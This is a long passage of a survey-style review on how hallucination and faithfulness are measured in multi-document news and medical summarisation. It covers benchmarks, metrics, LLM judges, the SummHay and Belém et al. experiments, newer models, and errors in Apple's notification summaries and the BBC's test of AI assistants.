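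In November 2026, GauntletScore reached 79.5, level with the best single model, nimble-v4-max. It asks three models from different companies about each part of a claim, and counts evidence against the claim only if two of them agree. Thirteen months earlier, *HalluGuard* (2025) listed a score of 77.6 for the general-purpose model Qwen3-32B, so progress on this benchmark has been slow. Differences of less than a point mean little, because GauntletScore's 95 per cent interval is 78.5 to 80.5.

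The 558 CNN/Daily Mail summaries in the example above are the part of the benchmark closest to ordinary news summarising, since each has several sentences and comes from a full-length article. GauntletScore scores highest on them, at 76.5, but the six other systems with the highest overall averages score only 64 to 68. QuestEval scored 70.2 on almost the same summaries in 2022, but with a pass mark chosen for that data, which the leaderboard doesn't allow.

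Hobbs and Hinson examined 15 of these summaries that GauntletScore classified correctly but one of its component models, used alone, did not. In eight, checking each sentence separately had exposed a single wrong detail. The component model caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. GauntletScore's strictness lowered its score on claims from Wikipedia, where it accepted 71 per cent of the supported claims, compared with 88 per cent for the component model.

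Some benchmarks insert errors instead of collecting natural ones. For *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert one error into each human-written answer or dialogue summary, in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. Detectors had to name the type of error. They did worse on summaries than on answers, and did best in English and worst in Hindi. Detectors could compare the altered text with the original summary, so they did not have to search a source document for evidence, which is much of the work in checking a real summary.

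### Long inputs and news clusters

Wan and colleagues tested metrics on eight sets of human labels for summaries of long inputs. Only two of the sets cover summaries of document clusters. One has 90 summaries of Multi-News clusters, and the other has 377 summaries from DiverseSumm, whose clusters of ten news articles focus on conflicting information. The other six cover summaries of long single documents, such as meeting transcripts, government reports, short stories and scientific papers.

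The researchers compared MiniCheck and GPT-4o as judges. They had each model check every summary sentence, either against the whole input or against one document at a time. In the second case, they combined the verdicts by taking the minimum, mean or maximum. The table leaves out the minimum, which did worst on average.

| Checker | Multi-News | DiverseSumm | Average of all eight sets |
|---|---|---|---|
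| MiniCheck, fixed-length chunks | 53.8 | 55.2 | 59.6 |
| MiniCheck, mean over documents | 64.5 | 46.0 | 58.1 |
| MiniCheck, maximum over documents | 56.6 | 49.3 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4o, whole input | 52.2 | 57.4 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o, mean over documents | 46.3 | 56.6 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4o, maximum over documents | 60.0 | 53.0 | 63.3 |

Wan and colleagues recommend taking the maximum, which on average did almost as well as giving GPT-4o the whole input. Two sets of single documents, medical papers and short stories, raise that average a lot, though each has only 40 summaries. MiniCheck with the maximum scored 84.8 and 83.0 on those two sets but averaged only 56.5 on the other six. No method in the table did well on both sets of real clusters, Multi-News and DiverseSumm. MiniCheck with the mean reached 64.5 on Multi-News but fell below chance on DiverseSumm, where the best score was only 57.4. Taking the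 maximum also did badly on DiverseSumm, with 49.3 for MiniCheck and 53.0 for GPT-4o. This would be expected if the articles conflict, because taking the maximum ignores any article that contradicts a claim.

These low scores have other possible causes. With only 90 summaries, the margin of error can reach 10 points, even when half are faithful and half are not. The Multi-News annotators graded summaries on a scale, and Wan and colleagues counted only those with the top grade as faithful, so a nearly perfect summary counted as unfaithful. Still, they used MiniCheck with the maximum for their findings on position in generated summaries, and on Multi-News that metric barely beat chance.

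The order of the documents also affected GPT-4o's verdicts when it judged the whole input. On Multi-News, balanced accuracy was 52.2 in the original order, 60.0 with the most relevant article first, and 56.7 with it either in the middle or last. Wan and colleagues say this shows a tendency to lose information in the middle of the input, but their figures do not show that clearly. The original order of Multi-News is random, but it scored lowest. On the medical papers, all three rearrangements raised the score, and on DiverseSumm none changed it by more than 2.4 points. Whatever the pattern, a judge whose verdict depends on the order of the same articles is unreliable. Checking one document at a time avoids this problem.

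Human labels for long inputs are scarce, so *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) tests six metrics without them. It uses GPT-4o to rewrite summaries in ways meant to keep the meaning, then checks whether each metric's scores stay the same. This test can show that a metric is unstable, but a metric that gave every summary the same score would pass.

### Medical reviews

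*Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) examined six fine-tuned systems' summaries of real clusters, the trial abstracts behind Cochrane reviews. Two annotators with biomedical training checked whether 597 of the summaries agreed with the reviews' conclusions on the patients, treatment and outcome, the direction of the effect, and the strength of the claim. Five raters also chose between pairs of summaries. The table gives each system's rank.

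| System | ROUGE | Patients, treatment, outcome | Direction of effect | Raters' preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMERA, version 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| PRIMERA, version 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| BART-large | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| LED | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Sentence extraction, then PEGASUS | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| BART | 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The system with the best ROUGE score was the worst at reporting whether a treatment worked. Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings, makes the disagreement precise. With n systems and a difference d between each system's two ranks, it is:

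ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

For ROUGE and agreement on patients, treatment and outcome, the squared rank differences add up to 58, so ρ = 1 − 348 ÷ 210 = −0.66. ROUGE's correlation with agreement on direction of effect is −0.26, and with the raters' preference it is 0.03. With only six systems, two unrelated rankings would give a correlation at least as strong as −0.66, positive or negative, about one time in six. The negative figures are therefore weak evidence that ROUGE ranks systems backwards.

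The results for individual summaries are more reliable because they cover nearly 600 summaries. ROUGE's correlations with the human judgements were all between −0.04 and 0.01, so a high score was no evidence that a summary had the right treatment or conclusion. One new metric, which extracts the patients, treatments and outcomes from both texts and counts the matches, correlated at 0.36 with human judgements of the same thing, but at only 0.03 with judgements of the direction of effect.

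Part of the problem may be that the systems reused stock phrases from their training summaries. Some seven-word sequences appeared in up to 70 per cent of the generated summaries. Phrases such as "there is insufficient evidence to support the use" state a conclusion, so a system can match the usual wording of a Cochrane conclusion without basing it on the trials.

Both the metrics and the annotators in this study compared each summary with a reference, so the study does not test metrics such as SummaC and MiniCheck, which compare a summary with its sources. *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (Hsu, Mei and Wang, 2025) comes closer to testing metrics of this kind. Its clusters had about 25 studies each, and two experts graded every summary against ten randomly chosen source abstracts. GPT-4's grades for factuality correlated with the experts' at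 0.55. A form of ROUGE that measures the share of the sources' words repeated in the summary did slightly better, at 0.59, while three metrics designed to measure factuality correlated only weakly.

The question put to the experts may explain this odd result. For each abstract, they judged whether the summary accurately reflected its key claim, so a summary that left a study out would tend to get a low grade for factuality. A metric that rewards repeating more of the sources would therefore tend to agree better with their grades. A reviewer who weighs 25 trials doesn't report the key claim of each, which could also explain why the Cochrane authors' own abstracts received the lowest factuality grade, 2.3 out of 5, compared with 2.6 to 3.3 for the models.

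GPT-4's grades also call for some caution. Its average factuality and coverage grades are identical to two decimal places in all seven rows of Hsu and colleagues' table. Either the model did not distinguish between the two questions or the table contains a copying error.

### Three domains and seven metrics

In *Can one size fit all?*, DeLucia and Dredze collected no human labels, but they ran their metrics on human-written references as well as on model output. This tests the metrics indirectly, because if a metric scores careful human writing far below model output, the gap needs an explanation.

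The study used real clusters from three domains: Multi-News, the related-work sections of Multi-XScience, and Reddit threads with summaries by paid crowd workers. It compared four models, each with a different approach. PRIMERA takes all the documents at once, Summ^N summarises chunks and then summarises the results, ConvoSumm extracts claims first, and Llama 3.1 8B works from a prompt. The study trained the first three on each domain in turn, gave Llama one example from that domain instead, and tested every version on all three domains. Four of the seven metrics compare the output with the reference summary: ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L, MoverScore (which also credits similar meanings) and UniEval's relevance score. The other three are UniEval's scores for fluency, coherence and consistency with the sources.

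Changing the domain mainly affected style. A model trained on news filled its summary of a Reddit thread with quotations, and one trained on science inserted citations. On Reddit threads, the three fine-tuned models each scored 0.21 on ROUGE-L when trained on such threads, but only 0.08 to 0.13 when trained on news. Llama changed much less. Its UniEval scores without an example in the prompt were within about 4 per cent of its one-shot scores. Of the four models, Llama had the highest average consistency score, 0.82, and the lowest ROUGE-1 score.

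The consistency scores for models tested on their own domain look reasonable until one compares them with the references.

| Domain | Models | Human-written references |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| News | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Science | 0.78 | 0.55 |

Part of the gap in science probably comes from a mistake in the data. PRIMERA scores 0.96 for consistency on science whether it was trained on science, news or conversation, and its other published scores on science are also the same for all three versions. Differently trained models are very unlikely to produce identical results, so the researchers may have scored one set of summaries three times. Without PRIMERA, the average for science falls from 0.78 to 0.72, still well above 0.55.

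There is good evidence that the metric is at fault. As DeLucia and Dredze argue, UniEval probably scores scientific prose too low because it was trained on news. That would explain the low fluency score for these references. Their coherence score is also only 0.43, compared with 0.80 for the news references. Truncating the input to fit UniEval is a less likely explanation, because science clusters average about 700 tokens and news clusters about 2,700, so truncation should have lowered the news references' scores more.

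But some of the references do contain unsupported details. One that DeLucia and Dredze print, about matching duplicate database records, names cosine similarity, TF-IDF and Soundex as early methods, but the two source abstracts shown with it mention none of them. Researchers writing a related-work section have read the cited papers, or at least know the field, while the dataset supplies only abstracts. Even a perfect metric would therefore give some of these references a low score. Both explanations are probably right, and having people check a sample of the references against their abstracts would show how much each contributes. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, which used other datasets, human readers and five LLM judges rated human-written summaries as more faithful than models' summaries.

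This matters for one of the paper's main findings, that models trained on conversation gain 18 per cent in factuality when applied to another domain. The figure is the average of eight relative changes in UniEval's consistency score, each measured from a model's score on Reddit threads to the same model's score on news or science. PRIMERA's rise from 0.65 on Reddit to the doubtful 0.96 on science counts as a gain of 48 per cent. But the two scores come from different test sets, so the rise may only mean that UniEval gives higher scores on science.

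A fairer comparison keeps the test set the same and changes only the training domain.

| Model | News test, trained on news | News test, trained on conversation | Science test, trained on science | Science test, trained on conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvoSumm | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| PRIMERA | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Summ^N | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 (one example) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

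Calculated this way, the average gain from conversation training is 8 per cent, and more than three quarters of it comes from Summ^N. The other three models gain about 2 per cent. Even Summ^N's gain may not mean that its summaries are more faithful. A model trained on science learns to write like the science references, which get low UniEval scores, so any other training could raise its score. Reddit summaries are also short and general (about 58 tokens, against 217 for Multi-News), so a model that imitates them makes fewer specific claims that could be wrong.

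### LLM judges and the people they are compared with

Large language models can process a whole cluster of documents, so many recent studies use them as judges. How well their scores match human grades depends a good deal on who did the grading. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries of single news articles, each graded by three experts and five crowd workers. One judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' grades and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'. The crowd workers' combined grades were reliable, so carelessness alone does not explain the low correlation. The experts' grades predicted the crowd workers' grades no better than the judge's scores did, and a judge 64 times as large did not close the gap.

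*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares two newer judges with the SummEval experts. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On consistency with the article, Gemma-3 reached 0.64 and Qwen-3.5 0.53, both below the agreement among the experts. On fluency, both agreed with the experts less than would be expected by chance. This may be partly because the judges were instructed to look for formatting problems, and all the SummEval summaries are in lower case.

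Results on meetings are similar. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a judge checked single facts in meeting summaries. Its kappa on faithfulness was 0.62 with one human annotator and 0.57 with another, again lower than the annotators' agreement with each other. The researchers sampled equal numbers of facts that the judge had accepted and rejected. It had accepted about 79 per cent of all facts, so in a random sample an annotator who always answered "supported" would have agreed with it about 79 per cent of the time.

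The measured rate of errors can also depend heavily on which strong model is the judge. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), GPT-5.2 found hallucinations in none of 1,000 summaries, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found them in 25.5 per cent. Five annotators then reviewed 100 cases in which the judges differed. They endorsed Claude's assessment in 84 per cent and GPT-5.2's in 38 per cent (they could accept both).

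Human labels can themselves be biased. In their work on averaging bias, Zhang and colleagues point out that if annotators pass summaries that are mostly right, a metric can top the ranking by doing the same, while a stricter metric is penalised for flagging errors that they missed. This bias is hard to detect from correlations. In a simulation based on AggreFact's CNN/Daily Mail summaries, annotators judged 60 per cent of the summaries by their average sentence and the rest by their worst. The resulting labels' correlations with the two ways of scoring differed by only 0.03.

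One way to correct some of a benchmark's wrong labels is to recheck those that a good detector disagrees with, as *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) does with human adjudicators. This cannot find an error that both the original annotators and the detector missed.

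## Large language models tested on documents with known facts

Human readers and automatic metrics both have to search the documents for evidence, and both miss some of it. Researchers can avoid much of that search by creating the documents themselves. They list facts, decide which documents will contain each one, and have a program or a language model write documents to fit. They then know what a summary should contain and where each fact is. But the documents also contain whatever the program or model added around those facts, which matters a great deal when researchers count errors.

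### Summary of a Haystack

Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Summary of a Haystack* for a test called SummHay. It has ten collections of 100 documents, and each document is about 750 words long. Five collections are news articles and five are conversations, such as doctor-patient appointments. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o generated about nine subtopics for each collection and around seven specific facts for each subtopic. A language model then wrote the documents one at a time, each around a random selection of facts, so that every fact appeared in at least five documents. For example, one fact planted in the conversations about an exam is that a student meditates for 15 minutes each morning with an app called Calm.

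The model being tested receives all 100 documents, about 93,000 tokens, and a question about one subtopic, such as how the students manage stress. It answers in bullet points and cites the documents behind each one. The prompt states how many bullet points to write, which is the number of planted facts on that subtopic. The scores are:

Coverage = average over all planted facts of 100 (fully covered), 50 (partly covered) or 0 (missing)

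Citation = average over the covered facts of the F1 between the documents cited and the documents that contain the fact

Joint score = average over all planted facts of coverage × citation F1

Laban and colleagues give an example with three planted facts. The summary fully covers one, about taking a five-minute break after every 25 minutes of study. It cites two documents for this, one of them correct, while the fact appears in five. Precision is therefore 50 per cent, recall 20 per cent and F1 29 per cent. The summary mentions Calm but not the 15 minutes each morning, so it covers that fact only partly, with a citation F1 of 73 per cent. It misses the third fact, about breathing exercises at bedtime. So:

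Coverage = (100 + 50 + 0) ÷ 3 = 50

Citation = (29 + 73) ÷ 2 = 51

Joint score = (100 × 0.29 + 50 × 0.73 + 0) ÷ 3 = 21.8

The summary also has a bullet point about the value of a structured schedule, which matches none of the three facts. This doesn't lower its score, except by using up a bullet point. SummHay measures what a summary leaves out and whether its citations are right, but it doesn't penalise invented content.

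The table shows results for the three strongest models of mid-2024, with GPT-4o as the judge of coverage. In the rows marked "selected", the researchers used their knowledge of where the facts were to choose the most relevant documents, and supplied only those, up to 15,000 tokens.

| Writer | Documents | Coverage | Citation | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All 100 | 66.1 | 16.2 | 11.4 |
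| Claude 3 Opus | All 100 | 76.2 | 22.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | All 100 | 70.0 | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | Selected | 76.6 | 54.6 | 43.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Selected | 81.4 | 50.7 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Selected | 67.6 | 64.1 | 44.6 |
| People | Selected | 74.5 | 73.9 | 56.1 |

The models found most of the facts even among 100 documents, but GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were poor at citing where they had found them. When given only selected documents, both covered more facts than the people did. The people had a higher joint score because their citations were better, but this lead is based on only ten summaries, which two people wrote in two-hour sessions.

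Changing the order of the 100 documents also changed the scores. GPT-4o's joint score rose from 11.4 to 24.1 when the relevant documents came last, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did best when they came first (47.1). Sorting also puts the relevant documents together, which may make them easier to cite, so position is not the only possible reason for the improvement.

### Points that match no planted fact

In *From Single to Multi*, Belém, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) reused the SummHay documents to study hallucination. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B on clusters of 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 documents. They drew 500 random combinations of each size for news and for conversations, except for pairs of conversations, of which only 341 were suitable. The clusters were much shorter than SummHay's, ranging from about 1,800 tokens for two articles to 9,900 for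 ten conversations.

The prompt requested a concise list of everything in the documents about one subtopic. Unlike SummHay's prompt, it did not state how many points to write. For each summary, the researchers calculated:

Recall = planted facts covered ÷ planted facts on the subtopic

False discovery rate = points that match no planted fact on the subtopic ÷ points in the summary

They averaged both over all the summaries and called the average false discovery rate the hallucination rate. An LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, did the matching. Partial matches counted as correct, which made a difference of less than 5 points for news but up to 30 points for conversations.

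Across the models and cluster sizes, the average rate was 20 to 45 per cent for news and 52 to 75 per cent for conversations. Belém and colleagues report that adding documents changed it by no more than about 5 percentage points for most models, and by up to 10 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Recall dropped more clearly as clusters grew. When instructed to include only facts that appeared in at least two documents, the models wrote shorter summaries, but the average rate rose by about 10 points for news and 4 for conversations.

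The researchers suggest that conversations are harder because they contain fewer names and figures. The number of planted facts probably matters as well. A pair of news articles contains an average of 5.2 planted facts on the subtopic, compared with 2.0 for a pair of conversations. Each planted fact can match only one point, so if a model writes five points about a pair of conversations with two planted facts, at least three points (60 per cent) will be unmatched, however accurate they are.

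An appendix has enough detail to check this explanation for three of the models. The last three columns show the percentage of points that matched no planted fact on the subtopic.

| Conversations | Planted facts on the subtopic | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 71 | 68 | 62 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 59 | 61 | 60 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 56 | 58 | 57 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 56 | 57 | 55 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 56 | 61 | 56 |

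GPT-4o's rate fell by 15 percentage points as the cluster grew from two conversations to ten, a larger change than the main text describes. Most of the fall came between two and three conversations, where the number of planted facts nearly doubles. The rate probably fell because the points in GPT-4o's summaries had more planted facts to match, rather than because the model became more truthful when it had more to read.

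### Topics that the documents do not cover

A user may also ask about something that the documents don't mention, such as the reliability of a product whose reviews discuss only its price. Belém and colleagues paired 250 of their examples with a subtopic that fitted the general theme but did not appear in the documents. They instructed the models to write "No insights found" in such cases.

The models often wrote a summary anyway. GPT-3.5 did so about 79 per cent of the time with conversations, and GPT-4o up to 44 per cent. Llama 3.1 did so least often, but even with news it wrote a summary 29 per cent of the time. The models generally made this mistake more often as the number of documents increased, especially with conversations, though Llama 3.1's rate changed little.

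This test has a clear right answer, so scoring it doesn't require matching points to a list. But it shows only that a model wrote something, and the points could be accurate statements about a related subject. A reader who had asked about reliability might then mistake remarks about price or delivery for an answer. This is also a fault in the summary, but a different one from inventing a breakdown.

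### What the errors were

To explain the rates, two of the researchers checked more than 700 points by hand against the source documents. They examined only summaries of two documents because larger clusters were too hard to check. The table shows the range of their results for news across the five models. An error could belong to several categories, so a model's percentages can add up to more than 100.

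| Category | Example | Errors when the prompt requested all facts (%) | Errors when it requested shared facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | A point that only restates the subtopic | 52–79 | 16–53 |
| Instruction not followed | An off-topic, repeated or unshared fact | 23–87 | 71–86 |
| Detail misrepresented | One person's opinion presented as a general claim | 11–36 | 9–17 |
| Fabrication | A claim that the articles contradict or do not support | 0–9 | 0–2 |

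Multiplying the percentages by each model's number of errors gives about nine fabrications among 443 errors, or 2 per cent. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 had no fabrications. These counts are approximate, because some of the published percentages are inconsistent with the totals beside them.

The misrepresented details are also unfaithful, since a summary that turns one person's opinion into a general claim goes beyond its source. When the prompt requested all facts, fabrications and misrepresented details together made up at most about 26 per cent of the errors. If that proportion held across the published rates for news, 5 to 12 per cent of all points would be unfaithful (0.20 × 0.26 and 0.45 × 0.26), compared with the 20 to 45 per cent counted as hallucinated in the paper. The true figure could be higher because, as Belém and colleagues note, fabrications are often slight changes in wording, which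 makes them hard to spot.

With prompts for shared facts, most errors were points that appeared in only one article. Like MDSummaC, this test penalises such points even when they are accurate.

Summaries of the conversations can contain even more accurate points that match no planted fact. Two conversations contain on average 5.2 different planted facts across all subtopics, 2.0 of them in both, or 3.6 per conversation ((5.2 + 2.0) ÷ 2). The same calculation gives 7.1 per news article. A conversation is about 750 words long, so much of it must be material that the language model added to turn a few facts into a dialogue. In GPT-4o's summaries of two conversations, 64 per cent of the points matched no planted fact on any subtopic. Some of these points may be inventions, but others could be accurate reports of the added material.

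Belém and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the list covers all the relevant content. When they read the points, they found that most of the wrongly labelled ones came from merging two ideas, not from gaps in the list. But another of their tests suggests that many unmatched points had a source. To find which document an unmatched point came from, they looked for a 50-character string that it shared with one of the inputs, and a point that copies that much text from an article is unlikely to be pure invention. Three of the five models drew such points slightly more often from the last documents.

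Points near the end of a summary also matched less often, partly because GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to finish with a general lesson. Opening remarks also caused a dip at the beginning. Yang and colleagues found a similar decline near the end of long summaries of single documents.

Some researchers define hallucination this widely. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) describe a classification in which failing to follow an instruction is a kind of faithfulness hallucination, such as writing a full paragraph when the user wanted one sentence. By that definition, a summary can be hallucinated even if the source supports every word. The definition is consistent, but a newspaper reader who hears that 75 per cent of a summary is hallucinated will probably assume that the model made most of it up.

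### A summary with ten points

An invented example shows how much the two meanings can differ. Suppose two articles describe a new tram line, and a model must list everything they contain about its cost. The articles were written around five planted facts on cost: the line cost £240 million, it went £40 million over budget, the government paid half, the council borrowed £60 million, and moving water pipes added £15 million. Both articles include the total and the overspend, but each of the other three facts appears in only one article. The model writes ten points.

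| Point | Matches a planted fact on cost | Supported by the articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The articles discuss the cost of the tram line. | No | Yes |
| 2. The line cost £240 million. | Yes | Yes |
| 3. It went £40 million over budget. | Yes | Yes |
| 4. The government paid half. | Yes | Yes |
| 5. The council borrowed £60 million. | Yes | Yes |
| 6. The final bill was higher than planned. | No, repeats point 3 | Yes |
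| 7. The line opened in May. | No, off-topic | Yes |
| 8. It has 14 stops. | No, off-topic | Yes |
| 9. Residents find the trams noisy. | No, off-topic | No, one resident complained |
| 10. Cost was an important issue for the council. | No, generic | Yes |

Recall = 4 ÷ 5 = 80 per cent

False discovery rate = 6 ÷ 10 = 60 per cent

Share of points supported = 9 ÷ 10 = 90 per cent

By the paper's definition, 60 per cent of the ten points in this summary are hallucinated, but only the one about noise is unfaithful. If the prompt had asked only for facts that both articles contain, points 4 and 5 would also count as errors, and the rate for the same summary would be 80 per cent.

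The summary is too long, and five of its points are generic, repetitive or off-topic, although the articles support them all. An editor could fix most of these problems by deleting lines. The complaint about noise is more dangerous because it looks like all the others, and an editor would have to go back to the article to find the mistake.

### Filters

Because many errors were generic, repeated or off-topic, Belém and colleagues tried several filters to remove them automatically from summaries of two documents. One filter kept only the first five points, while the others used a language model to identify points to delete. The table gives the changes in percentage points for GPT-4o on news. F1 combines recall with the share of points that match.

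| Filter | Unmatched points | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first five points | −6.1 | −4.7 | +2.5 |
| Delete off-topic points | −0.6 | −3.9 | −0.6 |
| Delete off-topic points, stricter setting | −1.9 | −8.6 | −2.6 |
| Delete points that restate the subtopic | −0.3 | −3.1 | −1.2 |
| Delete repeated points | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

Simply cutting the list to five points worked best. Five is close to the right number for news, because two articles contain an average of 5.2 planted facts on the subtopic. The filter therefore in effect supplies information about length that the prompt left out. On conversations, where two planted facts would be enough, keeping five points lowered GPT-4o's rate by only 2.2 percentage points.

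The filters for off-topic points reduced recall more than they reduced the error rate, although they targeted one of the most common faults. The researchers suspect that the classifier was poor at this task. They also found that many points mix useful and redundant information, so a filter that can only keep or delete a whole point either leaves in redundant information or removes useful information. None of these filters checks a point against the documents, so they would remove a fabrication only by chance.

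### Newer models

The rates of 45 and 75 per cent come from five older models, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on the models of 2025 and 2026. Newer models might do better, but they might well score badly for the same reasons if the prompt still did not specify a length. Several later studies test newer models on parts of the problem.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reran part of SummHay, using its questions with about 20 documents each. With the whole task in one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a joint score of 31.2, o3 30.7, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 29.3 and GPT-4.1 26.5. GPT-4o scored 23.9, about twice its 2024 result with 100 documents, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. The joint score combines coverage with citation and gives little indication of how often models invent facts.

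Models from 2025 still leave out more as the input grows. *Gavel* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and others on 100 long legal cases. Recall against a checklist dropped substantially in longer cases, while precision often stayed the same or rose. Belém and colleagues found a similar pattern with older models and far shorter inputs.

The closest recent parallel to the test with absent topics is a study of question answering, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026). Roig filled a database with invented people, organisations and facts, then used templates to turn it into documents. Because no language model wrote the documents, they had none of the added material that complicates SummHay. Some questions were about things that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer was a fabrication. Others were about details missing from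 a particular document.

Roig tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model fabricated answers to 1.19 per cent of these questions, and other leading models to 5 to 7 per cent. Some did far worse, including DeepSeek V3 at about 29 per cent. The lowest rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and at 200,000 tokens every model that could accept that much text had a rate above 10 per cent. Models that were good at finding facts were not always good at reporting that a fact was missing.

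These rates are lower than the 29 to 79 per cent that Belém and colleagues reported for some models, but the tasks differ too much for the comparison to show progress. A question about one missing person has a narrower answer than a request to summarise a subtopic, and a model can fail the summary task by covering a related subject, without inventing anything. Roig's results suggest that the problem gets worse with very long inputs. The earlier clusters, of up to ten documents, were too short to show this.

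The most recent models with published results for summarising real news clusters are from spring 2026. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* tested five of them on 245 clusters from DiverseSumm. Four claim-checking methods, all running on GPT-5.4, compared each summary with its source articles. The average scores are below, where 1 means that the articles support every claim.

| Writer | Support from the source articles |
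|---|---|
| Human references | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.763 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.758 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.753 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.745 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.737 |

Some of the quarter of model-written content marked as unsupported may reflect checker error. The human references also lose 18 points, and real articles come with no list of facts to show how much of that loss is due to the checker. The gap of 5 to 8 points between people and models is more informative, though GPT-5.4 was also checking its own summaries and came first among the models. Human readers also rated the references higher for faithfulness than the average model, by 0.32 points on a five-point scale across 24 of the clusters. The gap was 0.38 for new summaries that people wrote for the study, which the models could not have memorised.

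Better prompts slightly reduced readers' preference for human summaries. Across 120 examples from five datasets, readers judged the human summary more faithful than the models' 68 per cent of the time. This fell to 65 per cent when the models first listed the main claims with their evidence, and to 64 per cent when they checked and revised a draft. The revision may also have removed correct content where the models' confidence was low.

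Other automatic scores for current models are harder to interpret. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), GPT-5's zero-shot summaries of Multi-News clusters scored 27.5 on SummaC and 90.4 on AlignScore, and GPT-4.1's scored 26.8 and 86.8. The same summaries cannot be both mostly unfaithful and mostly faithful, so neither score can be read as an error rate. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-5's AlignScore fell to 50.7 on Multi-News but rose from 56.3 to 85.6 on arXiv papers. Such large changes in opposite directions may mean that the table's columns are in the wrong order, so they are poor evidence that examples make a current model less faithful.

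## Errors in deployed news summaries

Apple's iPhone software can condense a group of notifications into a single alert. The user supplies no examples, so this is an everyday use of zero-shot summarisation. In December 2024, within days of the feature's British launch, it produced an alert under the BBC's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione after the murder of Brian Thompson, the head of a health insurance company, in New York, but he had not shot himself.

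### Apple's grouped notifications

The alert merged three items, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. The other two concerned a Syrian mother who hoped Bashar al-Assad would pay for his crimes and a police raid on the office of the South Korean president, and both were accurate. The BBC complained to Apple and asked it to fix the problem. Apple declined to comment. Three weeks earlier, a similar alert had combined three New York Times articles and began "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported only that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. (The BBC could not verify the screenshot of that alert.)

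T3's *Apple Intelligence news notification summaries have been suspended* reports that Apple told the BBC in January 2025 that the summaries would be "temporarily unavailable" for news and entertainment apps. Brome (2025), in *Apple Pausing AI Notification Summaries for News*, says the change came in a test version of iOS 18.3 on 16 January, which also put the remaining summaries in italics. 9to5Mac reports that the public release kept the suspension. Apple promised to restore the feature in a later update and added a warning that errors in the summaries could misrepresent the original notification.

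The notifications were already on the phone, so the errors must have come from the summarising rather than from a search step. Willison (2024) understood that a small model with 3 billion parameters wrote the summaries on the device. The merged stories were unrelated, so they were not a cluster in the usual sense, and each false claim concerned only one of them. The BBC did not print the original Mangione notifications, so it is unclear whether the model confused two reports of the murder or misread one. We also cannot calculate an error rate from the two alerts, because Apple has not disclosed how many complaints it received.

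### The BBC's test of four assistants

AI assistants have a harder task, because they must find the documents before they summarise them. In December 2024 the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news, and in February 2025 it published the results as *Representation of BBC News Content in AI Assistants*. Forty-five BBC journalists who specialised in the topics rated the answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They found significant problems in 51 per cent of the answers.

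Two of the other headline figures are less exact than they look. The BBC reported factual errors in 19 per cent of the answers that cited its articles. The journalists found 45 errors in the 240 such answers shown in its rating tables, which gives 19 per cent only if no answer contained more than one error. The BBC also reported that 13 per cent of quotations from its articles were altered or missing from the article cited, but that figure is eight faulty quotations divided by 62 answers containing quotations. Some answers probably contained more than one quotation, so the true share of faulty quotations is likely to be lower.

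The BBC reports 362 answers, but the tables add up to 323, and the published rates match the smaller total. For example, 33 of the 72 Gemini answers in the tables had significant accuracy problems, which rounds to the published 46 per cent.

### Twenty-two broadcasters

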